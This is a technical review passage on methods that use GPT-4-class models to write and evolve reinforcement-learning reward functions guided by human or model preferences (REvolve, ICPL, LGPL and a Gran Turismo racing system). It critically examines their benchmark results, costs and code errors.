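Eureka builds each round on a single program, so it discards a reward with an excellent steering term if its collision term is poor. REvolve keeps many programs and recombines them, as evolutionary algorithms do. It randomly assigns the first 16 programs to 13 groups, called sub-populations or islands. Programs reproduce within their own group and occasionally migrate to another, which makes it harder for one early success to dominate the search. Most groups start with one program or none, so there is little to recombine at first.

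To produce a new program, the system picks a group, favouring those with high average ratings, and then picks parents from that group, favouring those with high ratings. Half the time, GPT-4 changes a single reward term in one parent (mutation). Otherwise, it combines the best terms from two parents (crossover).

In the paper's example of crossover, one parent reward function has a smooth speed term worth up to 1 but subtracts only 1 for a collision, so the two can cancel out in a crash at the target speed. The other parent subtracts 100 for a collision. The child combines the first parent's speed term with the second parent's collision penalty.

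The system then trains a policy with each child program, and people compare 30- to 40-second videos of the policies, choosing the better one or calling a tie. They also tick boxes for the aspects of the driving that they liked or that need work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback as text when the program becomes a parent. A child joins its group if its rating is at least the group's average. Hazra and colleagues use the average instead of the maximum to keep the programs varied.

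In one example, people approved of everything except the steering, which wasn't smooth enough. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the car's recent steering actions. GPT-4 changed the bonus for smooth steering from the first formula to the second (shown here with the scaling constant set to 1):

$$e^{-s/0.1} \quad\longrightarrow\quad e^{-(s/0.1)^2}$$

The bonus rises from 0.61 to 0.78 for small corrections ($s = 0.05$) and falls from 0.14 to 0.02 for jerky steering ($s = 0.2$). GPT-4 wrote that the change would tolerate small corrections and give the learning algorithm a sharper signal. The new formula does tolerate small corrections, but it sharpens the signal only for some changes in steering. A very erratic driver who improves from $s = 0.3$ to $0.2$ gains 0.09 under the old formula and only 0.02 under the new one.

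### Turning votes into ratings

REvolve uses the Elo system from chess to turn votes into ratings. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}$$

After a vote, A's rating changes to

$$r_A' = r_A + 32\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A wins, ½ for a tie and 0 if A loses. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

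Suppose A has 1500 points, B has 1600, and a person prefers A. The expected result for A was 0.36, so A gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points and B loses 20.5. If the person had preferred B, as expected, B would have gained only 11.5 points and A would have lost 11.5. The expected result is the Bradley–Terry probability on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of return. Each update is a small step that reduces the cross-entropy loss on the latest vote.

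The winner gains what the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1500. If people compared only policies from the same generation, the average would still be 1500 even if the driving had improved a lot. Ratings are therefore comparable between generations only if some votes link new policies to old ones. Hazra and colleagues note that ratings from different methods have the same limitation. They compare methods using a hand-written benchmark score and a separate round of votes.

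### Driving, running and opening a door

In the driving task, the policy receives a camera image and sensor readings and chooses among 66 combinations of steering and throttle. It has to drive for 1,000 time steps without crashing or breaking the speed limits. The benchmark score combines collisions, speed and distance covered. The version published at the conference ICLR in 2025 adds two tasks from standard robotics benchmarks. In one, a simulated humanoid runs, and in the other, a robot hand turns a handle and opens a door.

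The expert reward for driving is a weighted sum of terms based on established practice. The team tuned its weights by grid search in the simulator, and the best of the 17 weightings they list scored 0.653. For the other two tasks, they used the rewards that come with the benchmarks. As with Eureka's experts, the search budgets were unequal. A REvolve search of seven generations tries 112 programs and can change the formulas as well as the weights.

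Hazra and colleagues also ran Eureka in two forms. In one, people's votes and comments guided the search. The other, Eureka Auto, used the benchmark score and the automatic statistics on reward terms. REvolve Auto is the corresponding version of REvolve without people. The first version of the paper gives these benchmark scores for driving, from one search of five generations per method:

| How the search keeps programs | Automatic feedback | Human votes and comments |
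|---|---|---|
| Only the best one (Eureka) | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Many, in groups (REvolve) | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Three people who drove the same car with a steering wheel averaged 0.90 over 30 runs. The published version extends the searches to seven generations and runs each method twice. REvolve with human feedback still scores highest among the automated methods on all three tasks.

A new group of people, who had not voted during the search, then compared the best policies from each method. These are the resulting Elo ratings:

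| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

People preferred REvolve's policies to the expert's on every task. The Elo ratings imply that REvolve would win about 74% of votes against the expert reward on each task. Against Eureka with human feedback, it would win 61% on driving, 54% on running and 60% on opening the door. These percentages may understate the real gaps, because Elo ratings start out equal and separate only after many votes.

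The 11-point gap between REvolve and the human driver means very little, because a single vote between two equally rated policies creates a gap of 32 points. In the paper's first version, the human driver led by 61 points. The *REvolve* project page describes REvolve's car as smoother than Eureka's, better at turns, and free of collisions in the videos shown.

The benchmark score is also a weak basis for saying that a policy drives nearly as well as a person. Hazra and colleagues used the best reward functions to train new policies in two other driving environments, one of which had much heavier traffic. In the heavier traffic, REvolve's policy scored 0.68 and the human driver 0.75. But REvolve's car lasted an average of only 135 steps out of 1,000, compared with 99 for Eureka's and 71 for the expert reward's, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The team suggests that the policy's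 vision system sometimes missed oncoming cars. The small difference in score despite the large difference in steps supports the paper's argument for asking people.

### What the winning programs reward

The project page presents readable code as a safety advantage, because engineers can inspect and adjust it. Reading the code for the best driving reward shows that steering and road position sometimes have no effect on the reward, which its score of 0.84 doesn't reveal. The code adds terms for speed, staying near the centre of the road and steering smoothly, then limits the total to between −1 and 1. At any speed from 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second, the speed term is at least 1.5, and the total is always 1 unless the car crashes.

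As printed, the reward depends mostly on whether the car holds its target speed and avoids collisions. The steering and centring terms affect the reward only when the car's speed is outside the target range, for example while it is speeding up. To make them count all the time, an engineer would need to lower the speed term's weight or raise the limit.

The best reward for the robot hand contains a more obvious mistake. A term described as a distance cost is $-e^{-d/10}$, where $d$ is the distance from the palm to the door handle. It equals −1 when the palm touches the handle and about −0.95 half a metre away, so it slightly rewards moving away. The policy could still learn the task, probably because the code also rewards turning the door on its hinges and adds a bonus of 100 for opening it. As in Eureka, faulty lines can stay in the reward code if they do little harm.

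REvolve relies on GPT-4 to guess better weights from the comments. *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses preference learning to adjust the numbers inside evolved reward code. A set of critics labels pairs of trajectory segments by vote, and the system uses the high-confidence labels. The paper reports better rewards than human-designed ones, but the result depends on whether the critics judge the task correctly.

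### Votes and computing time

Ten people each judged 20 pairs of videos per generation, giving 200 votes per generation and 1,400 for a search of seven generations. Hazra and colleagues call this minimal feedback, but their cost analysis compares it with video datasets, not with the labels that robot reward models need.

By that second standard, 1,400 votes is a lot. The 2017 system needed only 700 comparisons for a simulated robot task, and people could make those in under an hour. Watching 1,400 pairs of REvolve's videos takes 12 to 16 hours, even if both videos in a pair play side by side. However, a driving reward model might need far more than 700 labels if it worked from camera images, as the 2017 system did on Atari games.

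The difference in computing is larger. Training one generation of driving policies took 16 A100 processors about 50 hours, so seven generations take just over two weeks and 5,600 processor-hours. The humanoid and the hand took about 24 hours per generation. A system that learns a reward model while training a single policy would need roughly 50 processor-hours for the same driving policy, plus the computing needed for the reward model. REvolve needs no more computing than a Eureka search of the same size, but it needs some extra storage, and people have to be available after every generation.

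The extra resources REvolve uses let raters judge finished behaviour. A rater who watches 30 seconds of driving can see how the car takes a junction, which a clip of one or two seconds would often cut off. The policy also has no reward model to exploit. It can still exploit errors in the reward code, and raters can catch these only if the effects are visible in the videos.

### Votes, comments or a larger population

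On driving, most of the improvement came from keeping many programs. Switching from Eureka's search to REvolve's, which does this, raised the score by 0.11 with automatic feedback and 0.12 with human feedback. Switching from automatic to human feedback raised it by only 0.02 with Eureka's search and 0.03 with REvolve's, and differences that small could be chance because each method's search was run only once. Still, human feedback didn't lower the score, even though the versions without it chose programs by the same benchmark score used to compare the methods.

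Human feedback made a bigger difference on the other two tasks. On opening the door, the best reward from REvolve Auto scored 0.64, and the best with human feedback scored 0.81. The humanoid's average speed was 4.71 with REvolve Auto and 5.67 with human feedback. On both tasks, REvolve Auto did about as well as Eureka with human feedback. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback was less informative on these tasks because it covered little more than speed or the number of steps needed to open the door. On driving, it included collisions, speed and distance.

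Even on those tasks, it is unclear how much the votes themselves contribute. The versions with people used both votes and comments, and the automatic versions replaced both. The votes decide which programs survive, and the comments guide GPT-4's revisions. Eureka did much worse without its statistics on reward terms, so the comments could account for much of REvolve's gain. A search in which people vote but GPT-4 receives only the automatic statistics would separate the effect of the votes from that of the comments.

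In REvolve's driving tests, producing new programs with both mutation and crossover worked best, followed by crossover alone and then mutation alone. This suggests that combining terms from different programs helps, but it doesn't show whether dividing the programs into 13 groups helps.

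## ICPL: human choices returned to the language model

A REvolve search used ten people and 1,400 votes. Yu and colleagues count only 49 comparisons, all from one person, for a search with ICPL (In-Context Preference Learning). The method is named after in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In ICPL, the examples are reward programs labeled good or bad according to the person's choices. ICPL doesn't convert the choices into ratings or train a reward model on them.

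### Two choices per round

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions. The system replaces any that crash until all six run.
2. The system trains one policy under each function and makes a video of each policy.
3. A person picks the best and the worst video.
4. The reward functions behind those two videos go back to GPT-4, labelled good and bad, with the values that each reward term took during training.
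5. GPT-4 writes six new functions, and the cycle continues for five rounds in total. The person then picks the best of the five round winners.

The prompt also includes a history of the search, with the training values for every earlier winner and a second language model's description of how each winner's code differs from the previous winner's. GPT-4 is instructed to revise the good program and not to build on the bad one.

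The person gives no reasons, so GPT-4 has to infer why they preferred one video. If the preferred program has both a term for staying upright and a smaller penalty for large actions, the choice alone doesn't show which mattered. REvolve's tick boxes supply some of that information. Yu and colleagues suggest adding written explanations to ICPL in future work.

The figure of 49 comes from treating each choice as a series of pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. With $K$ videos per round and $N$ rounds, the total is

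$$Q = N\big[(K-1) + (K-2)\big] + (N-1) = 5 \times 9 + 4 = 49$$

where the last four comparisons pick the overall winner. In practice a volunteer watches six videos and types two numbers. The count is also slightly generous to other methods, because a person who organised the comparisons well could find both the best and the worst of six with seven.

It isn't clear that choosing the worst video is worth the trouble. In a test with a simulated teacher, Yu and colleagues removed the bad program from the prompt, along with the training values of earlier winners and the descriptions of how they differed. Results were nearly the same or better on most tasks. Without these parts, an Ant robot scored 11.97 at running, compared with 12.04 with them, and a robot hand scored 13.66 at turning an object, compared with 13.23. A running humanoid did somewhat worse without them, and the score for opening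 a cabinet fell from 1.00 to 0.51. A search would need only 29 comparisons if the teacher didn't choose a worst video.

### Comparison with reward models and Eureka

Yu and colleagues tested ICPL on the nine Isaac Gym tasks that Ma and colleagues had used for Eureka. A simulated teacher picked the policies with the highest and lowest benchmark scores, and GPT-4 did not receive the scores themselves.

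The experiments compared ICPL with three methods that train a reward model: PEBBLE, which explores before asking questions; SURF, which adds the reward model's own labels; and PrefPPO, the rebuilt version of the 2017 system. Each of these three methods received 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000 comparisons. The teacher that judged the comparisons used the tasks' detailed reference rewards, which should provide more information than the benchmark score.

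Every method reached the maximum score on the two easiest tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball. The table gives the results on the other seven. Higher scores are better. The reward-model columns show the best result from the three methods. "Open loop" means that GPT-4 wrote 30 reward functions per search with no feedback.

| Task | Reward model, 49 comparisons | Reward model, 15,000 comparisons | Open loop | ICPL | Eureka |
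|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering (Quadcopter) | −0.901 | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Following a target velocity (Anymal) | −1.336 | −0.730 | −0.016 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Running (Ant) | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
| Running (Humanoid) | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
| Opening a cabinet (Franka) | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turning an object (Shadow Hand) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
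| Turning an object (Allegro Hand) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 25.25 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least 30-fold, which matches the ratio of 1,500 to 49. The reward models still performed worse even with 15,000 comparisons, so the two approaches never performed equally well in these results.

Raising the number of comparisons from 49 to 15,000 improved the best score only from 0.26 to 0.32 on one hand task and from 0.20 to 0.28 on the other, which suggests that a shortage of comparisons wasn't the main problem. The varying length of episodes in these tasks may be partly responsible. Because of it, Yu and colleagues trained the reward models on comparisons of whole trajectories instead of equally long segments, and they dropped SURF's cropping. With unequal lengths, a reward model can fit some preferences using length alone. The team also tried padding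 the trajectories to equal length and cutting them into segments, but this worked badly. Running PEBBLE's learning algorithm on the true reward would help show whether the reward model or the learning algorithm is the problem.

ICPL trains 30 policies per search but doesn't necessarily take more computing than other methods. On the humanoid task, which required the most computing of the nine, a search took 16.4 hours, compared with 16.6 for PEBBLE and 12.5 for SURF, each using 1,500 comparisons. PrefPPO took only 2.2 hours.

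To compare Eureka with ICPL, the team reran Eureka with six working programs per round instead of 16. ICPL scored higher on four of the seven tasks in the table, Eureka scored higher on two, and they tied on the cabinet task. But the two searches were very similar in this test, since both picked each round's winner by the benchmark score. Eureka also gave GPT-4 the scores, while ICPL gave it a bad example and a history of past winners. The near-tie suggests that GPT-4 needs to be told which program won but not by how much. The test provides little evidence about whether a person can replace the benchmark score, because the simulated teacher chose programs by that score.

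### The best of 150 policies

The scores above are maximums. The team measured each policy at regular intervals during training and kept its highest score. They then took the highest score across the six policies in each round, the five rounds in each search, and the five searches. ICPL's score of 12.04 on Ant is therefore the best of 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 policies. A reward-model method trains one policy per run, so its score is the best of five. The 49 comparisons cover only one ICPL search. All five searches would take 245 comparisons, plus a way to choose among their results, which the team did here using the true score.

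Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the main score comes from the strongest candidate rather than an average run. They report that ICPL's mean score is also consistently better than those of the reward-model methods.

The standard deviations they publish allow a rough estimate of a typical search. If five scores come from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. On Ant, ICPL's five searches had a standard deviation of 1.69, which puts their mean at about 12.04 − 1.16 × 1.69 = 10.1. The same calculation gives these estimated means:

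| Task | ICPL | Eureka | Open loop | PEBBLE or SURF, 15,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (Ant) | 10.1 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Running (Humanoid) | 8.1 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Turning an object (Shadow Hand) | 11.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 0.3 |

Five searches are too few to measure a standard deviation well, so small differences here are not meaningful. Still, ICPL's lead over Eureka on Ant almost disappears, and its lead over open-loop sampling grows on all three tasks.

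This calculation doesn't suit the cabinet task because scores there can't exceed 1, but the standard deviation still shows that the searches' scores varied widely. The best of ICPL's five searches scored 0.9999 and the standard deviation was 0.24, which is possible only if at least one search scored below 0.6. Someone who ran ICPL once on this task, which Yu and colleagues class as simple, could easily have ended up with a mediocre policy.

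### How far GPT-4 gets without feedback

Open-loop sampling is the most useful comparison for judging the feedback, because it uses the same language model and number of candidates. Its best scores were 78% of ICPL's on Ant, 90% on the humanoid, 72% on the Shadow Hand and 95% on the Allegro Hand, and it matched ICPL on the cabinet task. It also beat every reward model trained on 15,000 comparisons, so most of ICPL's advantage over those methods in the headline scores comes from GPT-4's existing ability to write rewards.

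The feedback still has value. In the estimated means on Ant, open-loop sampling falls behind PEBBLE, while ICPL stays ahead of both. Feedback seems to make a good result more likely in any one search, whereas open-loop sampling depends more on occasionally producing a good program by chance.

Open-loop sampling also needs someone to judge the policies at the end. A person would need 29 comparisons to pick the best of 30 policies, 20 fewer than ICPL requires, so ICPL's feedback adds only those 20 comparisons and the wait between rounds.

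In one of the simulated searches, the task was to make the humanoid run as fast as possible, and the best scores in the five rounds were 5.80, 6.11, 7.92, 8.13 and 8.23. Over the first four rounds, GPT-4 raised the reward program's weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.8 and reduced the weights on smooth movement and on staying near a target speed. In the fifth, it lowered the weight on speed to 0.7 and added a term for staying upright. These are small edits to one program, so later rounds have little to refine if none of the first six programs contains a promising idea. This may explain why Yu and colleagues found that results depend on how varied those six programs are.

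### Five volunteers

The team then replaced the simulated teacher with five student volunteers, who had no experience of the tasks and judged videos for five of the nine tasks. The team left out three tasks because GPT-4 could solve them without feedback. They also left out Anymal, in which a robot dog follows random velocity commands, because people couldn't tell from a video whether it was following the commands.

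| Task | Open loop | ICPL, simulated teacher | ICPL, volunteers | Volunteers' gain over open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 | 55.4% |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 19.2% |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 | 1.0% |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 | 13.3% |
| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 | 1.1% |

Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 18.4%, although the five gains they print average 18.0%. Most of it comes from the Quadcopter, and the other four tasks average 8.7%. The Quadcopter's score is its negative distance from the target, so its 55% gain means the distance fell from 0.041 to 0.018. A large percentage can mean little when the starting number is so close to zero, and this drop is less than a tenth of the standard deviation between searches, which was about 0.3 with either method.

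The comparison also mixes two language models, so some of the gain could come from the newer one. The volunteers worked with GPT-4o, but the open-loop scores come from the simulated experiments, which used an older version of GPT-4. On the other hand, the average search may have gained more than the table shows, because the scores are again the best of five searches. On every task except the Quadcopter, the volunteers' results varied either much less than the open-loop results or about as little. On Ant, the standard deviation was 0.37 with volunteers and 2.35 without feedback.

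Yu and colleagues describe one volunteer's search on the humanoid task. In the first round, the six policies had true scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94, which the volunteer couldn't see. The volunteer ruled out the two worst policies because the robots mostly spun on the spot, and correctly judged two others to be slow. That left the policies scoring 4.52 and 5.94. Their robots ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare, and the volunteer chose the slower one.

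The search recovered, with the chosen policies scoring 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98 over the five rounds, even though the volunteer missed the best policy again in the fourth. Choosing the worse of two good policies does little harm, because the language model still gets a decent program to revise. A wrong label can do more damage to a reward model, because it pushes the scores in the wrong direction and stays in the training data.

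A simulated teacher makes none of these mistakes. It can separate two running speeds that look the same on screen, and its choices never contradict one another. It can also judge Anymal, which people couldn't. Yu and colleagues describe their simulated tests as an easier, noise-free case, and note that such tests may miss people's biases, circular preferences and inability to rank some videos. These human limits may have mattered on the Shadow Hand, where the volunteers' score fell furthest below the simulated teacher's. People found it hard to see how far the object was from its target orientation, but they could count how often the hand reached it, because the target changes each time.

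Videos can't reveal every fault in the code either. In the humanoid search above, Yu and colleagues describe the first reward function as penalising excessive force, extreme joint angles and large actions. As printed, the code does the reverse. If $f$ is the total force in the joints, its contribution to the reward is

$$-0.01\,e^{-f/T}$$

This is −0.01 when the robot uses no force and close to zero when it uses a lot, so the code slightly rewards force. The other two penalties have the same fault, and all three remain in every later winner. In the second round, GPT-4o reduced $T$ from 1.0 to 0.1, commenting that this would make the term more significant. Instead, the term now gets close to zero at a tenth of the force it took before. These errors did little harm, because even at moderate speeds the speed term is around 100 times as large as all the penalties together. But volunteers had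 no way to notice the errors, and GPT-4o didn't correct the sign after receiving the training values.

The main burden on the volunteers was waiting. Each search took two to three days, with several hours of training before every new set of videos. ICPL requires far less human attention than the 2017 system, but someone has to be available at intervals over several days.

### A humanoid jump with no score

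The volunteers' five tasks all had benchmark scores, so solving them didn't require ICPL. Yu and colleagues added a task without a score, which was to make a simulated humanoid jump like a real person. They wrote simulator code that gave the language model measurements including the torso's position, the joint angles and the contact force under each leg. Two more volunteers guided the searches.

The most common behaviour was what the team calls a leg-lift jump, in which the humanoid raises one leg, pushes off with the other and then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. A score based on leaving the ground would favour this behaviour, but the team reports that the programs that produced it improved little in later rounds and never led to a natural jump.

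In the search the paper describes, the volunteer rejected the leg-lift jump in the first round and chose a humanoid that seemed to attempt a jump with both legs but never left the ground. A simple measure of height would have scored this failed attempt below a successful leg-lift jump, but the volunteer chose it because it looked like the start of the right movement. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off.

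The code again contains a term that doesn't match its comment. GPT-4o wrote that the term encourages the legs to extend and contract, but its value is highest when the average position of the leg joints is zero. The humanoid learned to bend its legs anyway. The reward also increases when the humanoid moves upwards and keeps force off its feet. The volunteer's choices determined which version of the reward was kept.

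For comparison, the team ran five open-loop searches of 36 programs each, and a volunteer chose the best of the resulting videos. Twenty other volunteers then watched that video and one from ICPL in random order, and 17 preferred ICPL's. If people had no preference, 17 or more would choose ICPL's video about once in 800 tries. The volunteers compared only two videos, as did the 20 students who judged Eureka's running humanoid, so the result doesn't show how often an ICPL search produces a good jump.

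ICPL's win over the open-loop method is more convincing because the open-loop method had more programs to choose from than a single ICPL search. This result is the paper's strongest evidence for ICPL, because the person supplied a judgment that no available score could replace. With six rounds, ICPL needs 59 comparisons by the team's formula.

### LGPL: choosing the numbers in a reward

Yu and colleagues contrast ICPL with Language-Guided Preference Learning (LGPL), which Clark, Hejna and Sadigh developed at about the same time for expressive movement in four-legged robots. In LGPL, the language model proposes only numerical parameters for a reward. People rank the resulting trajectories, and preference learning uses the rankings to find the best parameters.

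A list might, for example, specify how fast the robot should walk and how high it should hold its body. If someone asks for a cheerful walk, the language model can suggest several plausible combinations, and the person's ranking helps find the right one. This saves the person from comparing random combinations, most of which wouldn't look cheerful.

A full ranking also contains more information than ICPL's two choices. Ranking six trajectories orders all 15 possible pairs, while picking the best and the worst orders nine. LGPL can learn from those pairs numerically, whereas ICPL relies on the language model to interpret labelled programs in its prompt. But LGPL is less flexible, because if the right behaviour depends on something missing from the list of parameters, no ranking can add it. ICPL's language model can write a new term, as it did for staying upright in the simulated humanoid search.

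## Gran Turismo: reward code checked against stored preferences

REvolve and ICPL train a policy under every candidate reward before anyone judges it. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7 this would be very slow, because a fully trained driver takes about ten days on an A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma and colleagues therefore have a language model write more reward functions than they train, and use preferences from earlier rounds to drop half of them. (The first author here is Michel Ma. Yecheng Jason Ma is the first author of Eureka.)

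They compare the results with GT Sophy, a racing agent that has beaten top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined its reward over a long period.

### Ten programs, five drivers

Each search has four rounds, and each round works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions from a one-sentence goal, which is to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, and a commented list of the game's variables.
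2. A filter scores each function by how well its returns reproduce the stored preferences, and keeps the best five.
3. The system trains one driver under each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, compares the five drivers in all ten possible pairs. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these choices into a score for each driver, and the highest score wins.
5. A person watches the winner and writes comments, which go back to GPT-4o with the winning code and its training statistics.
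6. The ten new preferences join the store.

During the search, drivers train for only a fifth of the full time. The 20 drivers in a search therefore need the same total amount of training as four fully trained drivers, and training all 40 candidates would require the same amount as eight.

The stored preferences come from models, not people. GPT-4.1 processes up to three minutes of video of each driver, in 15-second clips, along with the game's frame-by-frame data, and describes how the two drivers differ. A language model then uses all the descriptions to pick a winner, and ties are not allowed. The only person involved in the search is one of the paper's authors, who writes the comments.

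To check these judgments, the team asked ten people who knew the game to label pairs from ten randomly chosen rounds. People agreed with one another on 79% of pairs and with the model on 74%. The model agreed with people on 71% when it had only the game's data, and on 63% when it had only the video. The people had only the video, so the model apparently used the game's exact measurements to compensate for interpreting video less well than people do. Such measurements may not be available for a robot watched by a single camera.

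### The trajectory alignment coefficient

The filter's score comes from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, who wanted to measure how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences without training a policy or knowing the true reward. They take pairs of trajectories that a person has compared, calculate the return of each trajectory under the reward function, and count how often the two orders match. The trajectory alignment coefficient is

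$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $Q$ the number in the opposite order, $X_0$ the number that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ the number that only the person ties. This is a version of Kendall's tau, the measure that Liang and colleagues used to test Robometer. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

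If a reward orders 8 of 10 pairs correctly and there are no ties, the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Ties matter mainly for sparse rewards. Suppose a reward that gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise orders 3 of the 10 pairs correctly and ties the other 7. Its coefficient is $3/\sqrt{10 \times 3}$ = 0.55, slightly lower than the 0.6 for the reward that orders two pairs incorrectly.

Ma and colleagues use a simpler version without ties and apply it to the average reward per step.

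The coefficient can also include gambles, ranked by their expected returns. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car gets a reward of 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A driving style with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rather stay parked. The other five pairs of these four options are ranked correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Changing the crash penalty to −100 would lower the gamble's expected return to −1, below staying parked, and raise the coefficient to 1.

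Designers often add terms to a reward to guide learning, and a good measure should ignore additions that leave the best behaviour unchanged. One well-known kind adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ at each step, where $\Phi$ is any score for states, such as closeness to a goal, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along an endless trajectory, everything cancels except the first value:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

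If all the trajectories start in the same state, every return shifts by the same amount and the coefficient doesn't change. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if the starting states differ, some choice of $\Phi$ can reverse a preference. Short recordings have a similar problem, because stopping after $T$ steps leaves a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ that depends on the state where the recording ends.

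To test whether the coefficient helps people, the team asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. The task was a smaller version of the hunger and thirst grid from Singh and colleagues' experiments. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs, with videos. With only this ranking and the two reward functions, they chose the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw each function's coefficient, they did so 93% of the time, and their average workload rating fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. Adding a plot of the two rankings raised the share of good choices only slightly, to 95%, but most participants liked that version best.

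The researchers ranked the runs by how long the agent avoided hunger, rather than asking a real domain expert. They used the same measure to decide which reward was better, so the ranking had none of the errors a person would make. The choices were also fairly easy. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward avoided hunger for fewer than 2 of 200 steps on average, compared with 30 to 52 for the better reward. An optimal agent avoids it for about 96. The coefficient therefore helped people avoid rewards that fail almost completely, but the study provides little evidence that it can identify the better of two decent rewards.

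In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners tuned reward functions themselves instead of choosing between two. When they used the coefficient, their final rewards led to higher success rates and they reported a 30% lower workload, though they still revised their designs 40 times. The paper also uses the coefficient as a training objective for reward models.

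### Racing against GT Sophy

Ma and colleagues ran their full system ten times and compared it with two reduced versions. One, much like Text2Reward, wrote a single reward per round and used human comments, but had no filter and no comparisons between drivers. The other kept the filter and the comparisons but used comments from a language model instead of humans.

Each final driver raced four laps against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, starting from last place. To measure sportsmanship, the team recorded how long each driver spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. They trained five GT Sophy drivers and used the longest time any of them recorded on each measure as the limit. Any driver that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

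| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that stayed within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Searches with a better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best driver's average distance from the leader (metres) | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 | 549 |

The human expert had more than 25 years of experience with the series and regularly ranks in the top 5% of players. All three versions produced at least one driver that beat the expert-built agent, though GPT-4o started from only a single sentence. But even the full system did so in only three of ten searches. The distances in the last row come from the best of ten searches, so they are better than a typical search would produce.

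The table gives stronger evidence for the human comments than for the extra candidates. If the full system and the one-reward version were equally good, the full system would win by three to one or better about three times in ten. Without human comments, the number of legal drivers fell from ten to three, a drop that would happen by chance only about once in 650 tries. GPT-4.1 chose the best driver both with and without the comments, so its preferences alone didn't keep the search within the rules.

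The team also ran the system once on each of two unusual goals, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. They judged both results successful by watching them, but had no score to report.

### Too few preferences for the filter

No version removes only the filter, so the race results don't show how much it contributed. Ma and colleagues tested it separately. They pooled the 400 preferences from all ten searches and calculated each reward's coefficient on random subsets. They checked how often the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the driver that GPT-4.1 preferred. The coefficient predicted this well above chance only when it was calculated from about 100 preferences or more.

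No search had 100 stored preferences. The store is empty in the first round, so the filter has no basis for choosing its five candidates. It holds 10 preferences in the second round, 20 in the third and 30 in the fourth. The team concludes that the filter probably did not help much. The figure of 100 may also be optimistic, because the subsets came from the same 400 preferences used to test the predictions, so a reward's score could depend partly on the comparison being predicted.

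Training more drivers per round would fill the store faster, since 15 drivers make 105 pairs. But it would add the training that the filter is meant to avoid, and the pairs would overlap heavily because they come from only 15 recordings. Reusing old preferences would require less training. The 400 from these ten searches could be used from the first round of an eleventh search with the same goal.

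Muslimani and colleagues could use fewer recordings because they chose them for variety. Their 12 runs, four poor, four middling and four good, make 66 pairs. They calculated coefficients for 54 reward functions from sets of this size, and again from 1,200 runs. Kendall's tau between the two sets of coefficients was 0.83, so if there were no ties, they put about 91% of pairs of functions in the same order. But the grid has only a few positions and two needs to keep track of, so a race with 20 cars probably requires many more recordings.

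The candidates being filtered were also similar. All 200 reward functions that the racing team analysed had terms for moving forward, avoiding collisions and staying on the track. When the team adjusted only the weights of these terms to imitate the best reward they had found, the correlation with that reward was nearly 1.0 on average. Good and bad candidates therefore seemed to differ mostly in their weights.

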